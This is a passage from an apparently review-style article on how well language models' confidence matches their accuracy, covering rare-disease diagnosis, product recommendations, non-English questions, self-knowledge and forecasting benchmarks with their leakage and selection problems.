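Scientists who have read the same literature also overestimate the effects that experiments will find. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) analysed predictions by 640 behavioural scientists in five studies. The scientists overestimated effects in all five, including the four below.

| Quantity | Average prediction | Actual result |
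|---|---|---|
| Extra weekly gym visits from an intervention | 2.5 | about 0.17 |
| Extra flu vaccinations per 100 people from text messages | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Increase in a target behaviour in trials by US "nudge units" | 4.98 points | 1.61 points |
| Chance that a published psychology study replicates | 54% | 32% |

In the first three cases, someone who predicted no effect every time would have been more accurate than the scientists. When predicting whether studies would replicate, the psychologists had a Brier score of 0.31, worse than the 0.25 from giving every study a 50% chance. GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. That looks no worse than the human forecasts, although GPT-4 was predicting different experiments. Bickley notes that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone, so the model and the people cannot have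 made all the same errors.

These results are consistent with publication bias misleading both scientists and models. Another explanation, from Bowen, is that people focus on the intervention and forget everything else that affects behaviour. A gym-goer who receives an encouraging message also has to deal with work, family and the weather. The same could happen in a simulation, because the prompt describes the scenario in detail but mentions little else that would be on a real participant's mind. This would help explain why simulated people react too strongly, even if the model had learned the right effect sizes.

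Comparing researchers with different levels of experience partly tests the two explanations. Researchers who run many trials see null results that never reach the journals, so they should be less biased if the published record is the problem. In the nudge-unit study, scientists who had run more than five trials overestimated effects by 1.44 points less than those who had run none. But the difference was not statistically significant, and the experienced group still overestimated them by 2.2 points. Seeing more null results may reduce the bias, but it does not seem to eliminate it.

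Models may also have learned to overestimate effects by imitating scientists who do so. Publishing more null results would not necessarily remove a bias inherited this way. The bias is not universal, however. Researchers have also found models that were underconfident about biological hypotheses and nearly calibrated in economic forecasts.

No one has yet proved that publication bias makes models too optimistic, and none of these studies measured whether models make larger errors in fields with stronger selection. A training experiment could test this more directly. Researchers could invent a science in which they know whether each hypothesis is true, then train one model on all the results and an otherwise identical model on a version with most of the null results removed. A third model could train on the reduced version plus documents describing the missing results. If the second model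 was too optimistic and the documents corrected this in the third, that would show that models can inherit publication bias and can learn to allow for it.

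## How models behave where little has been written

Thin coverage is easier to study than publication bias, because researchers can find the right answers and compare the model's answers with them. A clinic knows the final diagnosis of a patient with a rare disease, even if few people have written about that disease. A model will probably get more questions wrong on such topics, but its calibration gets worse only if its confidence falls by less than its accuracy.

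### Recall and frequency

Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found in 2023 that language models answer factual questions better when more of their training documents cover the subject. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews later work and reaches the same conclusion. It also reports that models need disproportionately more data to learn rare facts. Pretraining adjusts the model toward a fact found in 10,000 documents a thousand times as often as toward one found in ten, and later training on other text can overwrite the rarer fact.

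A model that has lost a rare fact can still predict text fairly well by choosing something common. Badhe and colleagues give the example of a model guessing that somebody born in 18th-century France was a peasant. The guess is sensible for a random person of the time, but people usually ask about those who became known for something else.

Coverage also varies by region. In one test described in the review, models ranked American holidays accurately but did much worse on cultural events in places with less online text, such as sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia. This shows that the models knew less about those places, but not whether they were correspondingly less confident.

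Early results may exaggerate the problem in current models. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. In 2023, 55% of the references that ChatGPT gave in short literature reviews were fake, but recent models rarely invent references. Hallucination in niche domains had also lessened but had not disappeared.

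### Diagnosing rare diseases

*One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on the recorded symptoms and signs of 2,000 real patients. Each model had to rank up to five possible diagnoses and state its confidence in each. The study compared ultra-rare diseases, which affect fewer than one person in 100,000, with less rare ones.

Accuracy was much lower on the ultra-rare diseases than on the less rare ones. Eight small open-weight models ranked the correct disease first in at most 4.6% of ultra-rare cases, although most of them did so in 33–41% of the less rare cases. The far larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro dropped from 48.2% on the less rare diseases to 18.6% on the ultra-rare ones. The table shows how the confidence of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, one of the eight small models, changed as its accuracy fell.

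| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Less rare | Ultra-rare |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 40.6% | 4.3% |
| Calibration error (ECE) | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| AUROC of token probabilities | 0.79 | 0.36 |

When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its expected calibration error (ECE) equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. If this was true of Qwen, its average confidence was about 83% on the less rare diseases and 77% on the ultra-rare ones, a drop of roughly 5 points, while its accuracy fell by 36 points. These figures are approximate, partly because the calibration analysis used a different rule for deciding whether a diagnosis was correct.

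Token probabilities became misleading. Their AUROC was well below 0.5, so a doctor who kept the high-scoring answers would tend to keep the wrong ones. One possible reason is that token probabilities partly reflect how common a phrase is, so a wrong answer that names a famous disease may score higher than a right one that names an obscure disease.

The model's stated confidence was much more useful, with an AUROC of 0.905 on the ultra-rare cases. The figure was 0.777 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, but only 0.571 for a 7-billion-parameter one and 0.509 for Llama-3.1-8B, which is close to chance. So a model can be badly overconfident about a thinly covered subject and still usually give its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones.

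Even excellent discrimination can't make up for a shortage of right answers. Qwen2.5-VL-32B returned answers for 901 ultra-rare cases and got about 39 right. If a doctor looked only at the 90 most confident diagnoses, at most 39 (43%) could be correct, even with perfect ranking. In practice, about 16% of the model's answers had the highest stated confidence, and 16% of those were right, which is nearly four times its overall accuracy on these cases but far too low to rely on.

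A simple program that compared each patient's findings with expert-written disease profiles ranked the right disease first in 25.6% of ultra-rare cases, so some of these patients could be diagnosed. However, the person who created nearly all the patient records also wrote many of the profile entries, which may have given the program an unfair advantage. With the strictest control for this, accuracy fell to 5.2%. Jiang and colleagues think this control removes too much genuine information, and the program scored 23.0% on patients from three independent collections.

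A rare disease can still be widely written about. In the full collection of patient records, neurofibromatosis type 1, a textbook condition, accounted for 35% of the less rare cases. When Jiang and colleagues gave every disease equal weight, the small models' accuracy on less rare diseases fell from about 40% to about 10%, only two to six times their accuracy on ultra-rare ones. Much of the original gap between the two groups therefore came from a few famous diseases.

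Jiang and colleagues could not count how often the training text mentioned each disease, so they compared diseases with similar numbers of patient records, a rough measure of how much attention each had received. The difference in accuracy hardly changed, but one of the two comparisons had only 13 pairs of diseases. They also cite a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, which found that accuracy rose with the number of mentions in PubMed, an index of medical papers, and did not decline with rarity. That study drew all its cases from published reports, so people had written about even its rarest diseases. Thin coverage is a plausible cause of the overconfidence, but neither study isolates its effect.

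### Recommending products that do not exist

Online shops also list huge numbers of products that hardly anyone writes about. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) gave four models a user's recent activity and asked for ten recommendations, each with a confidence from 0 to 100. Ravikumar then checked how many of the recommended items were in the catalogue. The three catalogues used contained 62,423 films, 150,346 local businesses and 890,874 toys and games.

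Depending on the model, 97–99% of the recommended films existed, compared with 39–51% of the toys. The models' average confidence stayed between 67% and 86% for every catalogue. All four were therefore underconfident about films and overconfident about toys, by 24 to 43 points. Confidence that hardly changes between subjects will be too low on an easy one and too high on a hard one, so testing a model on only one of them would give a misleading picture of its calibration.

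The same thing happened within the toy catalogue when Ravikumar divided users by the popularity of an item held back from their history.

| Toy recommendations | In catalogue, popular half | In catalogue, obscure half | ECE, popular half | ECE, obscure half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 52.1% | 28.2% | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 0.24 | 0.35 |

Mistral Large was nearly 50% less accurate on the obscure half than on the popular half, but its confidence did not fall. Adding the ECE to the hit rate, as for the rare diseases, gives an average confidence of about 86% on the popular half and 87% on the obscure half.

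These percentages were also poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, unlike the larger Qwen models' confidence in their diagnoses. When Ravikumar discarded the recommendations with the lowest confidence, the share of nonexistent items fell by at most 1.65 percentage points, whatever the model, catalogue or cut-off, and it sometimes rose.

The wording of the question may explain much of this result. Ravikumar thinks the models were rating how good each recommendation was, not how likely the item was to exist. In the same way, a shop assistant could be 85% sure that a child would like a wooden train without knowing whether the shop sells one. If so, the percentages show little about what the models could have reported if asked how likely each item was to exist.

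Two trials with a prompt that tied the question to the catalogue of local businesses gave mixed results. Llama-3.3-70B's confidence rose from 75% to 86%, and the share of its recommendations that existed rose from 87% to 98.5%. Claude became more underconfident, as its confidence fell from 67% to 53% while the share that existed rose from 86% to 91%. The new prompt changed the recommendations as well as the confidence, so its effect on calibration is hard to isolate.

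Checking whether a toy exists is also hard because one product can have many names. In a sample of toy recommendations, a popular matching rule found 94% in the catalogue, but a human checker found 49%. Ravikumar instead used a language model as the judge. It misjudged about 22% of the toys in the sample, but wrongly accepted about as many as it wrongly rejected. These errors are far too small to explain the contrast between films and toys, though the exact figures for toys are uncertain.

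### The same question in another language

Researchers can translate questions to hold the subject constant while varying how much text a model has seen in the language. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) describes research from 2022 and 2024 that found worse calibration outside English, especially in languages with little text or a structure very different from English. In one comparison in *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), accuracy was 54.9% in well-covered languages and 35.1% in poorly covered ones. The ECE rose from 0.17 to 0.27 and the AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.60. The Brier score in the poorly covered languages was 0.30, worse than the 0.25 that results from assigning every answer a 50% probability.

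In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured how closely confidence follows accuracy in 25 decision models, which are language models fine-tuned to give a probability for each of several options. A company might use one to decide whether a request is harmful or which department should handle it. They compared the models' answers to the same questions in English and 13 other languages. For each model, they also chose a confidence threshold above which its English answers were 95% accurate, and applied the same threshold to the other languages.

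| Language | Change in accuracy from English | Change in confidence from English | Accuracy above the English threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | −1.7 points | −0.9 points | 93.6% |
| Thai | −5.0 points | −2.4 points | 91.8% |
| Swahili | −7.3 points | −3.9 points | 90.6% |
| Tamil | −7.8 points | −5.0 points | 90.0% |
| Average of 13 | −3.5 points | −1.8 points | 92.6% |

Every model lost accuracy in every language, and on average confidence fell about half as much. The drop in confidence was 53% as large as the drop in accuracy in both German and Swahili, and 64% as large in Tamil. So confidence did not respond more weakly to lost accuracy in the poorly covered languages. The models were more overconfident there because they lost more accuracy.

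If a company used the English confidence threshold in Tamil, the error rate among accepted answers would double from 5% to 10%. This would be hard to notice from the share of answers accepted, which would be 80% in Tamil and 85% in English. To restore 95% accuracy in Tamil, the company could accept only 60% of answers. The models' confidence was still useful for ranking answers, with an AUROC of 0.853 in Tamil and 0.895 on the same questions in English.

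Calibration worsened mainly on knowledge questions, where average accuracy fell by 6.5 points but confidence by only 3.3. In Tamil, overconfidence on these questions grew by 8.4 points. On reasoning questions, average accuracy and confidence both fell by 1.4 points. A model can apply a method of reasoning it learned from English text when working in another language, but it may be less able to retrieve a fact when the question uses unfamiliar words.

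A model's accuracy in a language depends on more than how much text people have written in it. The eight decision models built on Qwen3.8 lost an average of 15.4 points of accuracy in Tamil, while those built on Google's Gemma 4 lost 4.0. Both developers could draw on the same public Tamil text, so their choices about data and training must matter a great deal.

The tests may also understate the problem. Human translators or native writers produced 64% of the non-English questions, and software translated the rest. Du and colleagues gave the models human and machine translations of the same reading questions. Accuracy was 94.1% on the human translations and 97.7% on a language model's, perhaps because the machine translations stay closer to the English. Questions translated from English are also likely to concern things that English speakers write about, so they can't show how well calibrated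 a model is on knowledge recorded mainly in Tamil.

Overconfidence outside English has causes besides a shortage of text. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) measured how often answers were wrong when the model used confident wording. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the rate was 11% in English and 18% in Mandarin, the highest of any language tested. Mandarin has an enormous written record, so something else must contribute, such as less post-training in the language or differences in how speakers express certainty.

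### Familiar names and missing details

Some evidence from a model's internal activity suggests one reason why confidence doesn't fall. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Anthropic researchers traced what determined whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, answered a question. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts.

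Researchers found that a language model has a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks a question. If the model recognises a name in the question, other features respond to it and suppress the default ones. The model therefore answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. It does not recognise the name Michael Batkin, so the default features stay active and it declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the recognition features while asking about Batkin, the model claimed that he plays chess.

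This system can fail when a name is familiar but the relevant detail is not. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. Recognising his name seems to have suppressed the default, even though the model could not recall one of his papers.

If other models work this way, they can decline questions about names they have never seen. They may be more overconfident about diseases, towns or authors that they have seen often enough to recognise but not often enough to describe. That would fit the rare-disease results, since a model may have learned the name of a disease but not its typical symptoms. But the Anthropic study examined a few cases in one model. It also concerned the decision to answer, not the percentages that a model states, and the same features may not control both.

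*How Self-Aware Are LLMs?* also suggests that recognition differs from recall, reporting that models judged their own knowledge much more reliably on recognition tasks than on recall tasks. Training a model to predict its own accuracy may not solve the problem. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) found that confidence learned this way tracked accuracy on questions similar to the training questions. On other questions it mainly tracked how consistent the model's outputs were, so it would miss errors that the model makes consistently.

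### When confidence is too low

Thin coverage can also make models underconfident. On ConfidenceBench's questions about unrecorded details, such as the colour of a street kiosk, the better models tended to give 25% confidence but were right much more often. If a model is right 45% of the time but always gives 25%, for example, its expected Brier score is 0.04 worse than if it gave 45%.

The prompt may have encouraged the models' underconfidence by telling them that 25 meant "guessing randomly among the 4 options". A model that classed a question as unanswerable could have given that number without considering whether some options were more plausible than others. ffrench-Constant and colleagues acknowledge that stated percentages may partly reflect how a model follows instructions. Asking the same questions without mentioning 25% would show how much of the underconfidence remains.

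Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was slightly underconfident on the benchmark's questions about unrecorded details but severely overconfident on those about the wording of famous books, such as the fifth word of the seventh chapter of *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets*. Nearly all its probabilities across the whole benchmark were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%. This fits the idea that familiarity switches a model from one level of confidence to another. Harry Potter is famous, even though few people could recite a particular word from the book, whereas the colour of a kiosk is obviously obscure.

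Underconfidence is usually less dangerous than overconfidence, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues point out, but it can still do harm. A doctor who ignores every suggestion that an underconfident model rates below 30% would miss some that are right half the time.

A model's own ability is another subject that its training text covers poorly, because most of that text was written before the model existed. *Do LLMs Know What They Are Capable Of?* tested whether models could predict their success at tasks. Every model was overconfident, though most were somewhat better than chance at telling which tasks they could do. Several became more overconfident as they worked through long tasks. A later version by Barkan and two co-authors (2025), *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that newer and larger models were generally no better at telling which tasks they could do,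 although Claude models did improve.

In a different kind of test, more recent models seem to underestimate their capabilities. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) reports this from quick experiments in December 2026 with the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Without a system prompt, the models could name their family, such as Claude, but not their version or size. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and its smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their own scores on the Epoch Capability Index, a measure of general ability, so the estimates hardly distinguished the stronger model from the weaker one.

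Variengien suggests that the models rely on training text about earlier, less capable systems. This is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the training text, so it cannot confirm the explanation. The experiment also does not contradict Barkan's results. A model could underestimate its general ability because its training text describes older models, yet overestimate its chance of completing a particular task because it does not predict what will go wrong.

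Variengien also gave the models web access and tools for writing code so they could test their own abilities. They barely changed their estimates. Most of the change came when a model worked out its training cutoff and inferred that it must have been released after that date.

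## Forecasts checked against later results

Events after a model's training cutoff give the cleanest test of its probabilities, because the model cannot have read about them. But the outcomes can take months or years to arrive, so researchers often use backtesting, in which they test models on past events and show them only what people knew beforehand. This is much faster, but it fails if the model can get the answer some other way.

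### How answers leak into a test

The most obvious source of leaks is the model's memory. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date does not work, because models cannot reliably judge which of their knowledge comes from after that date. Search engines leak answers too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example in which a search limited to earlier dates returned an article about how the Electoral College works. The article was relevant to the query only because of the events of 6 January 2021.

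Even background information can reveal the outcome a model is asked to predict. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* tested whether four models could predict which of 675 phase 3 cancer trials would run to completion. The US trial register lists each trial's planned enrolment, then replaces it with the number of patients who actually joined once the trial ends. The ratio of actual to planned enrolment by itself predicted completion with an AUROC of 0.755, while planned enrolment was no better than chance.

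The audit also shows why the choice of date matters. A common check for memorisation sorts trials by when their results appeared on the register and tests whether a model does as well on the newest ones. Without the enrolment figures, Claude Opus 5.5 had an AUROC of 0.915 on trials with results posted by 2022 and 0.886 on those with results posted from 2025 onwards. This small drop doesn't rule out memorisation, though it seems to suggest that the model was judging the designs. News that a trial had finished or stopped could have entered the training data well before its results were posted. Results appear on the register a median of 12 months after a trial's completion date, and all 675 trials had reached that date before Claude's cutoff.

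The models recognised many of the trials. Given only each trial's design, without the title, Claude produced the exact eight-digit register number 69% of the time. The figure was 66% for trials with results posted from 2025 onwards, so Claude recognised the newest trials about as often.

A better test uses only trials whose status became final after the model's training data ended. GPT-5.5's training data ended in December 2025, and the audit found 136 trials whose status became final that month or later.

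| AUROC without enrolment figures | Main set of 675 trials | 136 trials that became final later |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.899 | 0.722 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.844 | 0.647 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.828 | 0.590 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.716 | 0.574 |

Claude and GPT-5.5 still did better than chance, but the other two may not have. The later trials may have been harder to predict, so not having seen the outcomes may explain only part of the drop. Claude's cutoff was June 2026, so it could have seen the outcomes of 93 of the 136 trials. But it led GPT-5.5 by only 0.01 on those 93, and by 0.24 on the 43 that neither model could have seen. Memory therefore probably doesn't explain why Claude did better, though the larger lead is uncertain because only nine of the 43 trials stopped early.

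Given the full register entries for the main set, all four models underestimated the completion rate. Their average forecasts ranged from 66% to 71%, while 75% of the trials finished. Three models had Brier scores between 0.101 and 0.130, better than the 0.193 from a base-rate forecaster using older trials. DeepSeek scored 0.223 because it answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials. These scores include the effect of any outcomes the models had memorized, so they are weak evidence of calibration on outcomes absent from the training data.

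### Predicting the results of economics experiments

A study's findings can stay private for years after the work is finished, which makes them useful for testing forecasts. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave six models the registered plans of economics studies whose results first became public in 2026. Nearly all the studies were randomised experiments. The models had no internet access, and each forecast results only for papers released after its cutoff.

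Claude Opus 5 wrote the questions from the plans and GPT-6 Astra checked them, both without access to the finished papers. One question asked how many percentage points a set of treatments in a pricing experiment would add to the chance that a visitor bought something. Vivalt then converted the effects to standard deviations, so an effect of 0.1 is a tenth of the usual spread in the outcome.

The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers. GPT-6 Astra, the newest model, has a cutoff of 30 April 2026, so its test covers only the 862 questions from the 21 papers released since May. The table gives mean squared errors, with each paper counting equally.

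| Forecast | Papers since January | Papers since May |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.040 | 0.030 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.032 | 0.023 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 0.023 |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 0.024 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.074 | 0.035 |
| No effect every time | 0.086 | 0.040 |

GPT-6 Astra's error was about half that of predicting no effect. That benchmark is harder to beat than it sounds, because behavioural scientists in three of the studies described earlier would have done better by predicting zero. Half of Astra's forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect. The average miss was 0.098 standard deviations, and a few badly predicted papers account for much of the squared error.

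Some forecast error is unavoidable because a study's result differs from the true effect by chance. Where Vivalt could estimate this chance variation, it accounted for about two-fifths of Astra's squared error.

Vivalt also tested how well the average of earlier studies of the same intervention and outcome predicts a study's result. The mean squared error was 0.095 in an older collection of development research, but the effects there were larger than in the papers released since May. Scaling them down to match reduced the error to 0.035. Astra's error was lower, but the difference was not statistically significant.

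The forecasts were also about the right size. In Vivalt's data, a line fitted through the forecasts and results had a slope of 0.86 to 0.90 for the three newest models, where 1 would be ideal, which suggests that they exaggerated effects only slightly. GPT-4's simulated participants had produced effects about twice as large as the real ones. Asking directly for a forecast may avoid much of that exaggeration, but the models and studies also differed.

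To test calibration, Vivalt asked each model for an interval with an 80% chance of containing the reported result. For five models, the intervals contained 74.7–82.9% of the results. For GPT-5.1, the oldest model, they contained only 65.3%, the only rate that differed from 80% by more than chance could explain.

A model could get 80% of results inside its intervals without telling easy questions from hard ones, by giving every question an interval of the same width. Vivalt therefore checked whether the models gave wider intervals to questions they predicted less well, and they generally did. Some of this skill may come from noticing study size. A study's plan usually says how many people will take part, and small studies have noisier results, so a model could widen its intervals for small studies without knowing which effects are hard to predict.

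Leakage is hard to rule out even here. Vivalt searched for earlier disclosures and excluded papers whose findings had appeared in seminar abstracts, slides or the press. Vivalt also asked the models to report any results they remembered, and they reported some for the excluded papers but none for the chosen ones. This is weak evidence against leakage, because in the cancer-trial audit the models claimed to recognise 89–99% of trials, far more than they could identify by number. Stronger evidence is that each model still beat the average of the other papers after Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with those it had predicted best.

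Some plans also contained useful data. One described a pilot study of nursing-home admissions that had found racial differences of 11 to 20 percentage points. Removing papers with pilot findings cut the May sample from 862 questions to 251, but Astra's error rose only from 0.021 to 0.023.

### Questions from prediction markets

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025), published a year earlier, reported much less favourable results. It introduced KalshiBench, which uses questions from Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet on future events. Five models answered 300 questions that closed after 1 October 2025, the latest of the models' training cutoffs. They saw each question and its rules but could not search for news.

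Nel found all five models overconfident. Only Claude Opus 4.5 beat a base-rate forecaster, and the difference was small (Brier scores of 0.227 and 0.24). GPT-5.2 did worst, with a Brier score of 0.433 and an expected calibration error of 0.395.

But some of the models seem to have given a different probability from the one requested. The models had to answer yes or no, then give the probability that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave only one probability below 50%. Its probabilities were probably its confidence in whichever answer it gave. If a model answers "no" with 95% confidence and is right, treating the 95% as the probability of "yes" makes a very good forecast score very badly.

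| Model | "No" answers | Probabilities below 50% | ECE | Average confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.120 | 5 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.297 | 16 points |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.298 | 12 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.284 | 9 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 0.395 | 15 points |

The last column avoids most of the problem by counting a 5% chance of "yes" as 95% confidence in "no". All five models are still overconfident, but by 5 to 16 points. If GPT-5.2 had always stated its confidence in its own answer, its Brier score would have been roughly 0.25, about the same as guessing 50% every time. That would be slightly worse than the base-rate forecaster's score, but far better than 0.433.

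This also weakens Nel's conclusion, based largely on GPT-5.2's score, that extended reasoning harms calibration. The forecasting platform Metaculus compared eight pairs of bots that differed in how much their models reasoned. In every pair, the bot that reasoned more did better on a score that depends on the probabilities and not just the answers.

In a larger test, Li, Li and Cong (2026, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*) gave six models 3,000 questions from Polymarket, another prediction market, with no further information. On about 1,500 questions settled after June 2025, four Claude models did modestly better than a base-rate forecaster, with Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192 compared with about 0.216. An older Qwen model with 32 billion parameters roughly matched the base rate, and a smaller one did worse.

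The study treats all of these questions as later than the Claude models' cutoffs, but it lists cutoffs as late as January 2026. Of the four models, only Claude Opus 4.1, with an estimated cutoff of March 2025, could not have been trained on any of the outcomes. It also had the best score, so training on the outcomes is unlikely to explain the models' advantage over the base rate.

### Comparisons with superforecasters

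The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. Half its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and the other half ask about regularly updated data, such as share prices and economic statistics. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still modestly ahead.

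The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 the best system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system breaks a question into parts, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models.

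*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined ForecastBench scores on market questions as of 11 August 2026. The scores are on an index based on the Brier score, where a perfect forecaster would score 100 and one who always says 50% would score 50.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters (median forecast, 2024) | 75.6 |
| Copying the market price shown | 70.9 |
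| ForecastBench's own models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| ForecastBench's own models, not shown the price | 51.5 |

The market price makes a large difference. It reflects what many traders believe, so a model that copies it reuses a forecast that people have already made. Dominus found that 442 of 527 sets of forecasts were significantly worse than the market. None was clearly better after a correction for the number of tests, although Cassi and the superforecasters came close. The superforecasters had seen the prices too. ForecastBench therefore provides good evidence that AI systems can use human forecasts about as well as experts do, but weaker evidence that they can add information the market price does not already reflect.

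The comparison with people is also dated. Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human predictions all come from July 2024. The forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their predictions, although discussion and updating are central to their usual method. The institute acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but does not appear to have released results by early December.

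Metaculus avoids this problem by asking people and bots the same questions at about the same time. From January to April 2026, ten professional forecasters and a team of ten bots answered 99 questions. The bots could search for news but could not see the professionals' forecasts. The score for each question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals'. The bots averaged −1.25, so they typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 1% lower than the professionals did. In the second quarter of 2025, the score was −20, or about 18% lower.

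The remaining difference is not statistically significant. But the bots did well partly because Metaculus combined their forecasts. Individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot.

Neither comparison shows whether the systems are calibrated, because both use scores that combine calibration with discrimination. A chart of how often each system's 70% forecasts came true would settle this, but the institute's July report does not include one.

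### Why the tests disagree

Newer models explain part of the difference. GPT-5.1, the only model in Vivalt's study whose intervals were clearly too narrow, dates from about the same time as the models in KalshiBench. The bots on Metaculus also improved sharply within a year. But Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than Opus 4.1 when the models were given only the question.

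The amount of information a model has seems to matter at least as much. KalshiBench gave models a question and its rules, whereas Vivalt gave them a detailed study plan and ForecastBench's leading systems could search. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.170 for a small model that had neither search nor market prices, and 0.099 for runs with the price visible. Vivalt found that models tended to predict a study's results better when its plan was longer, though this did not hold for every model or source of plans.

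How well models forecast also depends on the kind of question. Most effects in economics are small, so a model that knows their typical size can give sensible intervals without understanding each study in detail. It has no such help with an election or a football match. In small samples on Metaculus, the bots beat the professionals by 3.5 points on questions with numerical answers but lost by 2.5 points on yes-or-no questions. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found that AI systems matched superforecasters on data questions before they did so on market questions.

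The rest of the disagreement comes from how researchers ask for probabilities. KalshiBench's worst result would look very different if the prompt had asked for confidence in the chosen answer. Recent models may well be close to calibrated when they have a good description of the problem and a clear question, and Vivalt's results are the best evidence for this. Those results do not show that a model will be calibrated when a user asks a one-line question about a topic the model knows little about.

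### Only reported results can be scored

Hindsight can also distort the choice of questions for a test on later results. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a company that shuts down. A researcher who later writes questions from news reports will find few articles about the company, and so will ask few questions about how it did after it closed. A researcher writing questions beforehand would have included some. The paper recommends keeping only questions whose outcome researchers could confirm by the time of the test, whatever that outcome was.

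*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions built from 4,760 published scientific advances. One question was whether, by December 2025, a method would show that a particular type of opioid drug strengthens pain relief in mice without worsening certain side effects. GPT-5.4 answered "no", reasoning that such a specific finding was unlikely to appear by then. The correct answer was "yes" because the question came from a paper that reported that finding.

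GPT-5.4's reasoning was sensible. If someone wrote down a thousand equally specific findings in advance, very few would appear by the deadline, so a calibrated forecaster would give each one a low probability. Questions taken from published advances make that forecaster look too pessimistic. The same problem affects the models' predictions of when advances would appear. GPT-5.4's predictions were too late by 9.5 months on average, but the test could not include advances that took longer than expected or never happened.

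Selection does not explain all the errors, however. The test also included altered versions of the findings, for which the right answer was "no". GPT-5.4 answered 49.1% of the yes-or-no questions correctly overall, so it could not tell real advances from altered ones.

Vivalt took questions from study plans, which avoids writing them with hindsight, but could score a question only if a result had been reported. Of the 14,103 questions, Vivalt could match only 5,307 to results. Further checks, such as whether the result answered the same question and could be converted to standard deviations, left 1,459, about 10% of the original number.

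Suppose a study plan lists ten outcomes. The treatment improves four of them by 0.2 standard deviations and has no effect on the rest, and the authors report only the four that improved. A model that predicts 0.2 for every outcome would have no error on the reported results. Over all ten, its mean squared error would be 0.024, worse than the 0.016 from predicting no effect every time. The model would score well on the reported results because it has learned which results authors report.

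The same applies to calibration. If intervals contain 80% of the results for the 10% of questions that Vivalt scored, they could contain anywhere from 8% to 98% of the results for all the questions, assuming that each has an answer. That range is far too pessimistic as a guess, because many questions went unmatched for reasons unrelated to the result, such as a paper reporting an outcome for a different period or group from the one in its plan. Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues also found that the missing economics results they obtained were null about as often as the published ones. If that holds for the studies in Vivalt's sample, including the missing results would not greatly change the measured calibration.

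Vivalt also drew the sample from papers that had already been released, so it left out studies that never reported findings. Prediction markets have less of this problem, because a market has to settle whichever way the event turns out. Metaculus cancelled only 30 of its 327 questions.

People choose the questions for prediction markets, and they choose ones that somebody cares about and that can be settled soon. Economists likewise run experiments on treatments they have some reason to think will work. Selecting by topic is less harmful than selecting by result, but it means the tests contain no questions that humans didn't think to ask. They also leave out questions that nobody expects to be answered by a particular date.

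Some of the missing results in economics could be recovered. Vivalt has kept the unmatched questions, and the researchers who ran the studies may have the data needed to answer some of them. If the models' intervals also contained about 80% of those results, that would be good evidence that the models had learned about the effects themselves, not just about which effects get into papers.

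## What training does to calibration and how far it carries

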